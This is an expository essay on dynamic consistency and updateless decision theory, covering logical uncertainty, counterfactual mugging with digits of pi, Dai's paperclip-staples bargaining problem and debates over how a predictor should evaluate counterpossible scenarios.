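# Dynamic consistency and deference to earlier beliefs about mathematics

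## Uncertainty about mathematics, plans and later selves

In decision theory, an agent is dynamically consistent, roughly, when what it wants its later self to do matches what the later self will choose. Changing tastes are the familiar cause of inconsistency, but learning can also cause it. An agent that sees how a coin landed may do something that it would have paid to prevent a minute earlier. The same can happen when an agent finishes a calculation without learning anything new about the world. For example, the earlier self may give a mathematical claim a probability of one half and make the plan that looks best at that probability. Once the later self has worked out whether the claim is true, the plan may look like a waste of money. Decision theorists disagree about whether the later self should carry it out anyway.

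### An uncomputed digit

Computers calculated the trillionth digit of pi years ago, but someone who has neither done the calculation nor looked up the answer has no reason to favor even or odd. Five of the ten digits are even, and nobody knows of a pattern in pi that would make either kind more likely, so a probability of 1/2 seems right.

Yet the definition of pi already fixes the answer, whereas tomorrow's weather is still open. Any program that correctly computes pi will print the answer if it runs for long enough. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim that mathematics or computation already settles but that the agent has not yet worked out. Such a fact is a mathematical coin when it is used in place of a coin toss.

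Ordinary probability theory does not allow that 1/2. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of everything that follows from them, including the parity of the trillionth digit. So its probability for "even" must be 1 or 0, whichever is correct, before it has calculated anything. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and no real reasoner meets it.

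One standard defence of the requirement is an argument about betting. Suppose the digit is in fact even, and an agent with probability 1/2 sells for 50 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is even. The agent loses 50 cents in every possible world, since the digit is the same in all of them, and defenders of the requirement take a guaranteed loss as proof that the agent's probabilities are irrational. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking replaced the logically possible worlds in this argument with the possibilities that the agent has not yet ruled out. The ticket is then an ordinary gamble, and a bookmaker who also has not computed the digit cannot know which side of the bet to take.

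In 1977, the statistician I. J. Good approached the question through computer chess. A program that searches further ahead revises its estimate of who will win, even though no piece has moved. Good called a probability that can change through thought alone a "dynamic probability". On this view, an agent may reasonably assign a claim probability 1/2 before a calculation and a probability near 1 after it. More recent algorithms called logical inductors formalize the idea.

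### Actions and policies

Updating is the usual rule for changing an agent's probabilities when it observes something in the world. The new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is the old probability of H and E together, divided by the old probability of E. For example, a fair die shows a six with probability 1/6, but if someone truthfully reports that the number is even, the probability of a six rises to 1/3. Expected value is the average payoff weighted by probability, so a ticket that pays $12 on a six is worth $2 before the report and $4 after it.

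A policy is a rule that specifies an action for each thing the agent might observe or calculate. If the ticket costs $3, "buy if the report is 'even', otherwise don't" is a policy, and its expected value before the report is 50 cents, because it gains $1 half the time. An updateful agent waits for the report, updates, and picks the action with the highest expected value under its current probabilities, so it never needs to consider policies. An updateless agent ranks whole policies by their expected value under an earlier probability distribution, then takes the action the best policy prescribes for the observation it got.

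In the die example both agents buy the ticket on "even" and leave it on "odd". They agree because the expected value of a policy π splits into separate terms, one for each possible observation o:

EV(π) = Σₒ P(o) × V(o, π(o))

Here P(o) is the probability of observing o, and V(o, π(o)) is the average payoff to an agent that observes o and then does what π prescribes. Each choice π(o) appears in only one term, so picking the best action after each observation also maximizes the total.

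The split requires that the probability of each observation not depend on the policy, and that the payoff after one observation not depend on what the agent would have done after a different one. Both conditions hold for dice and weather, but may fail when other agents can predict the policy. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* draws nearly the same boundary: updateless theories suit problems in which the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given any input at all, while updateful theories suit only problems in which it depends solely on behaviour given the actual input.

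Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a case in which the first condition fails. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher who has its source code can predict it perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. After deployment the virus lies dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and deploys it only when quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is deployed, the agent does better by paying. But a policy of refusing is better than a policy of paying, because a researcher who foresees a refusal never deploys the virus and the agent loses nothing.

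### Three ways to follow a plan, and two kinds of consistency

Theorists of dynamic choice distinguish naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers, and the stock-market agent can illustrate them all.

A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will follow through. A naive trader plans to refuse, but when the virus arrives, the trader compares the two losses again and pays.

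A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and considers only the plans that it will carry out. The sophisticated trader predicts that it would pay if the virus arrived, so it rules out the plan to refuse. It plans to pay if the virus arrives, and it follows that plan.

A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the outset and later follows it because it was the plan, even if the act it requires now looks worse, taken on its own, than an alternative. The resolute trader would refuse, so it never hears from the researcher. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is rational to be resolute.

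In the weaker, textbook sense, an agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out its plans. The sophisticated trader meets this standard, unlike the naive one, but it still loses $100 million, and it foresaw the loss. Suppose someone had offered it, before any of this began, a lock on its bank account that the researcher could inspect and nobody could open. If it was sure that the researcher would otherwise strike, it would have paid any amount less than $100 million for the lock. Buying the lock would be a case of binding, in which an earlier self fixes what a later self will do, either by making a commitment or by rewriting its own decision procedure.

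In the stronger sense of dynamic consistency, an agent's earlier self never prefers to bind its later self. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) apply a version of this idea to any two agents, or to one agent at two moments. The first trusts the second if, given the opportunity to modify it, the first does not prefer to. They add that such a claim only makes sense relative to a particular set of possible modifications. Deterrence is one of their examples of trust failing. If retaliating would leave an agent worse off, and it decides after each attack whether to retaliate, it cannot credibly threaten to do so, although before an attack it would like to be able to.

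Discussions of updateless choice nearly always use "dynamic consistency" in the stronger sense, and the term has that sense from here on. The difference in usage causes confusion. A philosopher who says that a sophisticated chooser is dynamically consistent and a decision theorist who says that it isn't may agree on every fact about how it behaves.

### Counterfactual mugging

The trader's policy affects which observations it will make. In the best-known problem in this literature, the second condition fails instead, and the payoff on one branch depends on what the agent would do on another. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) imagines a perfectly honest being called Omega that can predict what an agent would do even in situations that never occur. Omega tosses a fair coin. On one outcome, it asks the agent for $100. On the other, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent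 would have paid on the first outcome. Demski and colleagues use $10 and $100, which are easier to work with, and have Omega ask for money when the coin lands heads.

| Policy | Heads (Omega asks for $10) | Tails (Omega rewards payers) | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10 | +$100 | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Now the coin lands heads and Omega asks for payment. Paying loses the agent $10 and gains it nothing. Nesov ruled out other reasons to pay. The game happens once, the payment changes nothing else in reality, and in a postscript he asks readers to assume that the coin lands the same way in practically all the branches of a many-worlds universe, so practically no other version of the agent collects the prize. An agent that knew of the game in advance could have bound itself by contracting with a third party to lose $1,000 if it kept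 Omega's $100. In Nesov's story, the agent first hears of the game after the toss, when it is too late for such a contract.

The disagreement between the agent before the toss and the agent after it comes down to one number. Let p be the probability that Omega asks. The paying policy is then worth

100 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 100 − 110p dollars,

which is positive when p is below 10/11, or about 0.91. Before the toss p is 0.5 and the policy is worth $45. After the agent sees heads p is 1 and the policy is worth −$10. The agent's desires are the same throughout, unlike those of a dieter who smells dinner. It wanted dollars before and it wants dollars now, and only its probability has crossed the threshold. Nor does an earlier self always favour paying. One that was already 95 per cent sure that Omega would ask would put the paying policy at −$4.50 and would have no wish to see it through.

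Agents that follow either of the two most common decision theories refuse. Under causal decision theory, an agent weighs what its act would cause, and under evidential decision theory, it weighs what its act would be evidence for. In their usual form, both theories have the agent update on heads first, after which the $100 has probability zero and adds nothing to expected utility. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls both theories dynamically inconsistent here, because the agent refuses Omega when asked but would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. This uses the stronger sense of the term, since a sophisticated causal reasoner would foresee its refusal, plan on it and carry it out.

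The argument does not need perfect prediction. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q whatever the agent's policy, a payer collects the $100 on tails with probability q and a refuser collects it with probability 1 − q. Paying has the higher expected value in advance if q exceeds 0.55.

The argument does need an earlier probability distribution that gives Omega's game enough probability. In the comments under Nesov's post, readers brought up a reversed being, "No-mega", who rewards exactly those agents that would have refused Omega. One of them worked out when paying is the better policy. In the dollar amounts above, a payer expects $45 if Omega turns up and a refuser expects $100 if No-mega does, so paying is better only while the probability of No-mega is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. Another commenter noted more generally that the rational commitment depends on which of the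 two beings one expects to meet.

### Updateless decision theory

An agent can pay Omega while knowing that the coin landed heads. It pays because paying is the best policy given its earlier probability of 1/2. An agent defers to an earlier belief when it acts on its earlier probability although it now has a different one. This deference affects only what the agent does, not what it believes.

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, turned the idea into a general procedure. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates his post to 13 August 2009, five months after Nesov's, and notes that the name "updateless decision theory" came later. Dai starts from a decision algorithm that receives all its memories and sensory data as input and must return an output. The algorithm has a list of programs that might describe the universe, and preferences about how each one runs. For each possible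 output, it estimates how the programs would run if it returned that output on that input, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never sets the probability of some programs to zero and rescales the rest.

Under this scheme, counterfactual mugging can be written as a few lines of code. On heads, the program subtracts $100 from the algorithm's balance if the algorithm outputs "give $100". On tails, it adds $10,000 if Omega's prediction routine, run on the same algorithm, returns "give $100". The algorithm's output therefore affects both branches, and "give $100" has the highest expected utility if the prediction routine is accurate enough.

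An updateless agent still uses its observations as fully as any other agent when the best policy calls for it. Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a score for accuracy. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to answer with the share of red balls among those remaining, which is 5/10 at first and then 4/9 if the first ball was red. An ordinary Bayesian would give the same answers.

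Demski and colleagues write Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1.0, as a one-line rule. In a slightly simplified notation, with s for the agent's own policy, it reads

s(o) = the action a that maximises Eₚ(u | s(o) = a)

where u is the agent's utility and Eₚ is the expected value under the prior p, the distribution that the agent had before it observed anything. The condition s(o) = a means "I do a when I observe o". An updateful agent would also condition on o having happened, and the missing step is all that "updateless" refers to. In the mugging, "I pay on heads" scores $45 under the prior and "I refuse on heads" scores nothing.

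UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which can go wrong when several actions need to be coordinated. Demski and colleagues give an example in which an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second round, and asks again. The agent earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture, and it knows these payoffs throughout. Suppose that in one round the agent assigns probability g to being disposed to press green in the other. The expected value in dollars is then 10g for green and 5(1 − g) for red, so the agent presses red if g is below 1/3. This can happen in both rounds, leaving the agent with $5 when it could have earned $10.

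Dai repaired this in 2010 by having the agent choose everything together. The rule for UDT 1.1 is

s = the policy π that maximises Eₚ(u | s = π)

In the button game, choosing green in both rounds is the best of the four policies, at $10. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes an algorithm that first computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, without using any input, and keeps the best mapping. When an input arrives, the algorithm looks up the corresponding output. If it remembers the mapping, it never has to compute an expected utility again.

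This design is impractical. With two actions and thirty possible observations, there are more than a billion policies, and Demski and colleagues object that a powerful agent could not feasibly settle its whole policy in one computation. Realistic agents have to do new thinking when a situation comes up, and they learn things by doing it. The formulas for UDT 1.0 and 1.1 don't specify whether or how p should change as a result. Dai's original post gave the algorithm a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply its beliefs about logical consequences, and called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem.

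An agent that is updateless about its observations could still use the result of every finished calculation to update the probabilities by which it judges its policies. Or it could be logically updateless and treat the result of a calculation as it treats seeing the coin. It would then choose a policy for responding to the result, but evaluate that policy with the probabilities it had before calculating. Logical updatelessness seems like the natural extension of paying Omega. It is also stranger, because the coin might have landed tails, whereas a digit of pi could never have been different, and an agent with more computing power would not have been uncertain about it in the first place. Once calculation has replaced an earlier self's probability of 1/2 with certainty, should that 1/2 still affect what the later self does?

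## The case for deferring: a wager on an uncomputed digit

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) turns counterfactual mugging into a problem about calculation by replacing the coin with a digit of pi. Omega tells the agent that it has computed the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, that the digit is 8, and that it is asking for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on an even digit.

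With the smaller stakes of the coin version, Omega asks for $10 if the digit is even and, if it is odd, gives $100 to agents who would have paid. Before calculating the digit, the agent has no reason to favour either parity, so it values the policy of paying at $45, as with the coin. Once it works out that the digit is even, an updateful agent refuses to pay, although its earlier self would have spent any sum below $45 on a device that forced it to pay.

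### One bit and one bet

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) turns this wish into an argument about how to design an agent. Suppose an AI has to write a program P that will play Omega's game with the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't compute the digit, P will be able to, and the AI keeps whatever P wins. The only choice that matters is whether P pays when Omega asks. Choosing "pay" is equivalent to taking a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. An AI that gives each parity a probability of 1/2, and is willing to bet on its probabilities, takes the bet. It therefore wants P to pay even when P has a proof that the digit is even. If the AI would refuse in P's place, it is not dynamically consistent, because it would prefer a successor designed differently from itself.

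The argument depends mostly on the step from the bit to the bet. Choosing "pay" is a bet on the digit only if Omega, when the digit is odd, hands over the prize exactly when the AI has chosen "pay". This is easy to arrange with a coin, but with a digit that P can calculate, it depends on how Omega makes its prediction, and most of the later dispute is about that.

Even someone who accepts every step of the argument may hesitate to accept its conclusion. P has proved that the digit is even, so Omega's demand is like asking for the money because 2 + 2 = 4. To pay anyway, P needs what the 2012 post's author calls a "logical prior", a fixed set of starting probabilities for mathematical statements that P keeps using to make decisions, no matter what P later proves. Just as an updateless agent with an ordinary prior still cares about a world in which the coin landed the other way, one with a logical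 prior would still care about worlds in which 2 + 2 = 5, and would accept bargains that help its copies there. The author found this startling and left open whether an agent that bets on digits of pi can avoid it.

Some of the strangeness comes from the choice of example. An AI that already knew that 2 + 2 = 4 when it wrote P would expect a policy of paying on that condition to lose $10, so it would write a P that refuses. A commenter under the post made the same point using the claim that 1 is not equal to 1 as the "coin". The argument applies only where an earlier self was uncertain. But a later self with far more computing power may find the millionth digit as obvious as its earlier self found 2 + 2, and by this argument it should still pay.

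The relevant earlier probability is the probability that Omega asks for the fee, which can differ from the share of even digits in pi. Omega may choose which digit to use, whereas nobody chooses how a fair coin lands. If Omega searched for an even digit in order to collect the fee, the agent should have expected a request all along, with a probability above 10/11, the point at which paying stops being worthwhile. Nesov answered that, as in the original problem, Omega's decision to run the game does not depend on the game's parameters.

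The two outcomes also don't have to be equally likely. Take 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), a tower of five 2s, which has nearly 20,000 digits and begins with a 2. Someone who doesn't know the first digit can use Benford's law, a pattern in the leading digits of many kinds of large numbers, which gives an even first digit a probability of about 39 per cent. If Omega asks for $10 if the digit is even and offers only $9 if it is odd, the policy of paying is still worth about 0.609 × 9 − 0.391 × 10 = $1.57.

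### A trade between paperclips and staples

The 2012 post responded to a bargaining problem that Wei Dai had published a week earlier in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). An agent wakes up with the sole goal of maximising the number of paperclips. Omega tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and the agent confirms this with its own calculation. Because the digit is odd, Omega has put the agent in control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given control to an agent that maximises staples, in a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples.

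The staples maximiser now asks for control. It argues that before either of them knew the digit, they would both have wanted a deal in which whoever ended up in control handed it to the other.

| Millionth digit of pi | Agent in control | Result without the deal | Result with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd (the actual case) | Paperclip maximiser | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10²⁰ staples |
| Even | Staples maximiser | 10¹⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |

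At a probability of 1/2, the paperclip maximiser expects 5 × 10⁹ paperclips without the deal and 5 × 10¹⁹ with it, ten billion times as many. The staples maximiser's expected number of staples rises by the same factor. The earlier self would turn the deal down only if it thought the chance of an even digit was less than about one in ten billion. The later self knows the digit is odd, so it gets 10¹⁰ paperclips if it keeps control and none if it gives control up.

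Dai saw a problem with either answer. If the staples maximiser is right, the agent should apparently honour deals that it would have made before learning facts it now knows. Dai asked whether this includes deals it would have made without knowing that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staples maximiser is wrong, it is unclear whether the agent should have agreed to the exchange even before it knew the digit. One suggestion in the comments was to go back to the moment when the agent could first have bound itself. For an AI, that is when its programmers write it, and what they knew about mathematics at the time would determine which facts it should treat as open.

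One commenter first advised the paperclip maximiser to keep everything, because both parties know the digit and the staples maximiser has nothing left to offer. Someone replied by supposing that Omega had explained the set-up before the agent could compute the digit, and had offered to turn it into an agent that would later give up control. Accepting would multiply the expected number of paperclips by ten billion, so what would be wrong with it? The commenter could not say, and admitted being confused about how to decide such cases. While trying to restate the problem, the commenter noticed that, oddly, learning the digit makes an agent's prospects worse whichever way the digit turns out. An agent that knows it is in control can get at most 10¹⁰ of what it wants, and one that knows it isn't gets nothing, both far below 5 × 10¹⁹.

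Dai meant the case to inform a practical choice. Two people with different goals are building an AI together. They could agree now on how much weight it will give each goal, although they don't know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it could serve either of them. Or they could have the AI set the weights by a bargaining formula later, when it knows more. A third option is to follow the staples maximiser's example and bargain as though they knew even less than they do.

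The paperclip maximiser has to guess how the staples maximiser would act, although no predictor has to guess what the paperclip maximiser will do. The deal is worth 10²⁰ paperclips on "even" only if the staples maximiser would have given up control in that case, and commenters agreed that there is no point in trading with an agent whose decision procedure one knows nothing about. So the paperclip maximiser has to work out what a staples maximiser would do after calculating that the millionth digit of pi is even, even though no correct calculation gives that result.

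### Winning both ways

The earliest objection to paying came from a commenter on Dai's *Torture vs. Dust vs. the Presumptuous Philosopher* (2009), a post about what agents should infer from the fact that they exist. The objection predates Nesov's version of the problem, and his post began as a reply to it. The commenter imagined an agent that can't compute the digit now but will be able to later, and concluded that it should want its later self to act on its own calculation, because the agent then wins whatever the digit turns out to be.

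Suppose the later self refuses if it calculates that the digit is even and pays if it calculates that the digit is odd. If the digit is even, Omega asks for payment, and the agent refuses and loses nothing. If the digit is odd, Omega simulates the agent to find out whether it would pay. The simulated agent does the same calculation, gets "odd" and pays, so Omega gives the real agent $100. Before the digit is calculated, this policy has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 = $50, which is $5 more than always paying. If this is right, the earlier self wants its later self to calculate the digit and act on the result rather than defer.

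Nesov replied that the commenter had Omega predicting the wrong thing. Omega wants to know what the agent would do if the digit were even, and a simulation in which the agent correctly calculates that it is odd doesn't answer that. He illustrated this with the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and an agent whose program contains a line to this effect:

if Is_Odd(Pi(n)) then give $100

Here Pi(n) is a procedure that calculates the nth digit. If Omega runs the program as it stands, the test comes out true and the program pays. But Nesov's Omega first performs surgery on the code. It replaces the expression Is_Odd(Pi(n)) with "false" and runs what remains:

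if false then give $100

The altered program doesn't pay, so the agent gets no prize. The surgery creates no contradiction, because Omega replaces the procedure for computing pi with a fixed value rather than making a correct procedure return a wrong digit. The result is an ordinary program that differs from the original.

The two predictors reward different policies:

| Policy | Omega runs the program unaltered | Omega replaces the result with "even" |
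|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $45 | $45 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if the calculation gives "odd" | $50 | $0 |

The commenter and Nesov are therefore describing two different games rather than disagreeing about how to play one. An earlier self could read the best policy from the table if it knew which game it would face, but Omega's words, "if you'd have paid on even", could describe either.

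The coin version has no such ambiguity. In Dai's program for it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Omega's prediction routine receives the agent's algorithm and the input "heads" separately. Omega can change the result of the toss without changing the algorithm because the result is an input, whereas a digit that the agent calculates is produced by the algorithm itself.

### What "if the digit were even" can mean

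Nesov hoped his example would dispel the thought that a coin could have landed differently but a mathematical truth couldn't have been different. This has some merit, since in a deterministic universe the coin couldn't have landed differently either, as *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020) points out. People imagine that it could have because they lack information about the toss, much as they lack the computing power to work out the digit. The same post also notes that the cases differ, because two consistent worlds fit everything the agent knows about the coin, but only one fits what it knows about pi.

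A ban on all impossible suppositions would also rule out more than this problem. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic program that has to choose an action. Logic settles which action it will output, but to compare its options, the program must ask what would happen if it output something else. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose premise is logically impossible. An agent that refused to consider any counterpossibles couldn't deliberate.

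It doesn't follow that every counterpossible has a definite answer. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most experts think this is false. It seems clear that if P equalled NP, internet encryption would fail, and this would still seem clear after a proof that P does not equal NP. But in classical logic anything follows from a false mathematical premise (the principle of explosion), so "if P equalled NP, encryption would be safer than ever" is just as provable.

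The trouble shows up in procedures that choose by searching for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a search that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in turn and returns the first one for which arithmetic proves "if the agent does this, that outcome follows". They test it on an agent that always outputs "Low". The actions High, Medium and Low would yield 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that this agent does not output "Medium", so it also proves that if the agent outputs "Medium", the outcome is 3. A search that considers Medium before High will therefore report Medium as the best action.

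According to Soares and Fallenstein, this failure doesn't arise when a search procedure evaluates itself. If the procedure could prove that it wouldn't take some action, it would act on a spurious proof about that action, which would undermine the first proof. The same argument doesn't apply to an Omega that reasons from a false claim about pi. If the digit is odd, arithmetic proves that it is odd, so it also proves both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses".

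A commenter on the 2012 post proposed that Omega believe whichever of these two statements has the shorter proof. Suppose the agent's code tells it to pay whenever Omega asks. Then a few lines are enough to prove that it pays if the digit is even, whereas a proof that it refuses must calculate the digit in full to reach a contradiction. Omega would count this agent as a payer, which seems right. The original poster was delighted with the idea, but another reader asked what happens if the parity of the digit itself has a very short proof. Even an agent willing to pay might then have no shorter proof that it pays, and it would lose the prize for a reason unrelated to what it would do.

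Soares and Fallenstein also consider diagrams whose arrows show what depends on what. One node stands for the output of the agent's algorithm, and the agent evaluates an action by changing that node and following the arrows. This works well when two identical programs play against each other, because the same node determines both moves. But nobody has a general method for drawing the diagram. Such a method would have to recognise the same algorithm when it is written in a different programming language or deliberately scrambled, and it would have to show how a change in one algorithm's output affects others that never refer to it.

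Nesov's surgery has a similar problem. In his example the digit enters through one visible expression, but he noted that an agent's knowledge of it might be buried in scrambled low-level code. He thought the meaning of the problem would identify the right part, because an agent that considers what to do "if the digit is even" must be using something in its mind that represents that question. A commenter asked whether the agent should still pay if the coin was the parity of the 10,000th positive integer, or simply of 0. It is unclear what Omega would have to alter to find out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. Nesov accepted that the surgery gets harder the more a fact pervades an agent's thinking, but he still trusted the generalisation.

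The commenter went further and concluded that the question has no objective answer, because what Omega computes depends on the details of its source code. An agent that knew those details, and stood to gain enough, would rewrite itself so that Omega's procedure gave the answer "pays". The commenter inferred that no decision algorithm is consistent across all problems of this kind, since an agent using any given algorithm would sometimes want to replace it with another. If so, a wish to bind one's later self may reflect how a particular predictor reads programs rather than a defect in how that later self decides.

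Dai proposed another way to understand Nesov's version, in which the agent is uncertain about its own source code. Suppose its calculation returns "even". Either the digit is even and Omega is really asking for money, or the digit is odd and the agent is a simulation whose code Omega has altered to return "even". The agent can't tell these cases apart, so it doesn't know the digit. Paying costs $10 in the first case and secures $100 in the second, so the agent pays. Dai liked this account because it lets the agent believe that a mathematical truth couldn't have been otherwise. Someone replied in the thread that the uncertainty lies elsewhere, because an agent can know its code completely and still not know what the code will do.

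If Dai's account applies, the agent pays because of what it believes now and does not need to defer to an earlier belief. But the account requires Omega to predict by running an altered copy of the agent. If Omega instead reads the answer off the source code, there is no copy that the agent might be. The copy also has to care about money that only the original will receive. And the account does not help an agent that remains certain about the digit after considering that it might be a copy.

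### Two reasoners with the same beliefs

The comments on Nesov's post raise the suspicion that the answer depends on Omega's code. *Doubts about Updatelessness* develops this into an argument that the problem is unfair. Its examples use logical inductors, which work like markets where many simple programs, called traders, bet on mathematical sentences, and the prices serve as probabilities. A universal inductor is, roughly, a logical inductor that hasn't been shown any theorems. It learns when its probabilities are conditioned on new information.

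A universal inductor seems like a good model of an earlier self that hasn't yet calculated anything, and one attempt to build an updateless agent used it that way. The agent had a deductive part, which would produce mathematical facts, and a decision part, which would choose in advance a policy for responding to whatever facts arrived. The decision part would rate policies by the universal inductor's probabilities from before any deduction. In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, it was supposed to be uncertain about the digit and so choose to pay.

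The attempt failed because a powerful universal inductor isn't uncertain about the digit. It gives more probability to sequences that a short program can generate, and pi is one of them. A sequence that matches pi for a billion places and then departs from it takes a longer program, since the program must specify where and how to depart. So once the inductor has seen enough of the early digits, it gives a high probability to the correct value of a distant one, even without being given any arithmetic. Its uncertainty is about which theory or sequence it is dealing with. The earlier self in Nesov's problem, by contrast, knows that the digits are those of pi and has a program that would print them, but doesn't know the output.

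*Doubts about Updatelessness* analyzes how such an inductor behaves in a mugging decided by a distant binary digit of pi. If the digit is 1, Omega gives $2 to an agent that would have paid, and if it is 0, Omega asks for $1. The inductor is nearly certain of the true digit before it chooses a policy. It therefore values paying at almost $2 and becomes a payer if the digit is 1, but values paying at almost −$1 and becomes a refuser if the digit is 0. Against an Omega that looks only at the chosen policy, the inductor gets the best possible result in both cases.

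To stop it, Omega would have to simulate an inductor that believes in the wrong digit, which means deceiving its traders. Some of them calculate pi by well-known methods, and others by methods that no mathematician has discovered yet. Some estimate the digits by random sampling, some work on encrypted data, and some check their own operation and report an error if somebody changes a bit. A consistent lie about one digit would have to spread to everything connected with it, and eventually to all of mathematics. Alternatively, Omega could alter only the calculations of pi that it recognises.

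Suppose two inductors, A and B, play a game where the true digit is 1. Both are nearly certain of this, and each pays if it thinks the digit is 1 and refuses if it thinks the digit is 0. Most of A's influential traders calculate pi in obscure ways that Omega's surgery misses, while most of B's calculate it in ways that the surgery catches. Omega simulates each inductor as it would be "if the digit were 0". The altered A still believes the digit is 1 and pays, but the altered B believes it is 0 and refuses. Omega therefore rewards A and gives B nothing. Since A and B have the same beliefs and follow the same rule, the difference in reward comes from how they calculate pi, not from how they behave.

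If A and B knew how Omega's surgery worked, both would want to pay whenever they detected the marks it leaves. That is a reason to outwit one particular predictor, and it has little to do with caring about a world in which pi is different. *Doubts about Updatelessness* draws the stronger conclusion that we cannot even ask coherent questions about such worlds, so an agent can handle the hard cases by choosing a policy early or rewriting itself, but not on any principled basis.

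The argument is convincing against surgery as a general account of "if the digit had been different", but it is less damaging to the policy of always paying. An agent that pays whenever Omega asks, without consulting its own calculation, gets the reward whether the surgery succeeds, fails or partly succeeds. The unfair treatment affects agents that try to collect the reward when the digit is odd and avoid paying when it is even. An earlier self that will meet Omega but doesn't know how it predicts has to weigh these policies. Let r be the probability, when the digit is odd, that Omega's simulation convinces the agent that it is even. In the table's dollar game, acting on the calculation is then worth $50 × (1 − r), and always paying is worth $45. Acting on the calculation is better only if r is below 1/10.

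### Versions with a definite answer

Stating some versions of the game exactly does not require solving the general problem of counterpossibles. In a version that Nesov himself offered, Omega picks the position of the digit at random and predicts what the agent would do if the draw had produced a position with an even digit. This counterfactual changes the position but leaves pi as it is. The agent therefore faces an ordinary random event that it learns about through a calculation, and the case for paying is as good as it is with a coin.

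In another version, the agent learns the digit only from Omega's report. The commenter who denied that there is an objective answer to "what would you do if the digit were even?" accepted that there is one to "what would you do if you were told that it was even?" Omega finds it by running the agent's program on the input "even". *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* uses the same device, in which the input may describe an impossible situation but the program's response to it is a fact. If the agent cannot check the report, it has the same information in the real game as in the simulation, so it must respond the same way in both. Paying is then the better policy in advance, as with the coin.

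That post also describes a symmetric game, in which Omega asks for $100 whatever the parity and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the parity been different. An agent that always pays gains $9,900, and one that never pays gets nothing. The earlier self's probability of 1/2 makes no difference, since paying is better on either parity. The post's author took this as support for paying in the one-sided game as well. A commenter doubted that it would persuade anyone who wasn't already convinced. Someone who cares only about the actual digit can pay in the symmetric game, because paying is better given that digit, and still refuse in the one-sided game when paying would lose them money.

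The same commenter suggested a card game without Omega. Alice gets a High or a Low card, may show it to Bob, and does better the less likely Bob thinks it is that her card is High. Bob reports his honest probability. Suppose Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. If she shows every Low card, she loses nothing on those, but Bob infers that any hidden card is High, so she loses $1 on each hidden card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob stays at 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. So she wants to be a player who keeps a Low card hidden, although once she holds one she could save 25 cents by showing it.

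To turn the card into a mathematical coin, let a program that produces random-looking numbers choose it, so that neither player can predict the result in practice. It was then mathematically determined that Alice's card would be Low. Bob can still respond to her strategy without imagining different mathematics, as long as he knows how she plays and can't work out the card. This version makes the best case for deference, because what Alice does with a Low card affects the payoff on a High one simply because Bob doesn't know which card she has.

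The gap reopens if the agent can check the digit. If Omega tells the simulated agent that the digit is even when it is odd, the agent can calculate the digit, then pay when its result contradicts the report and refuse when its result confirms it. It again wins whether the digit is odd or even. A commenter on the 2012 post posed a dilemma: if the agent verifies the digit, "would you have paid after verifying that it was even?" has no definite answer when the digit is odd, and if the agent doesn't verify it, Omega can lie. In the symmetric game, the same trick would earn $10,000 instead of $9,900, but it is hardly worth trying because a 1 per cent chance that the simulation fools the agent's check would cancel the gain.

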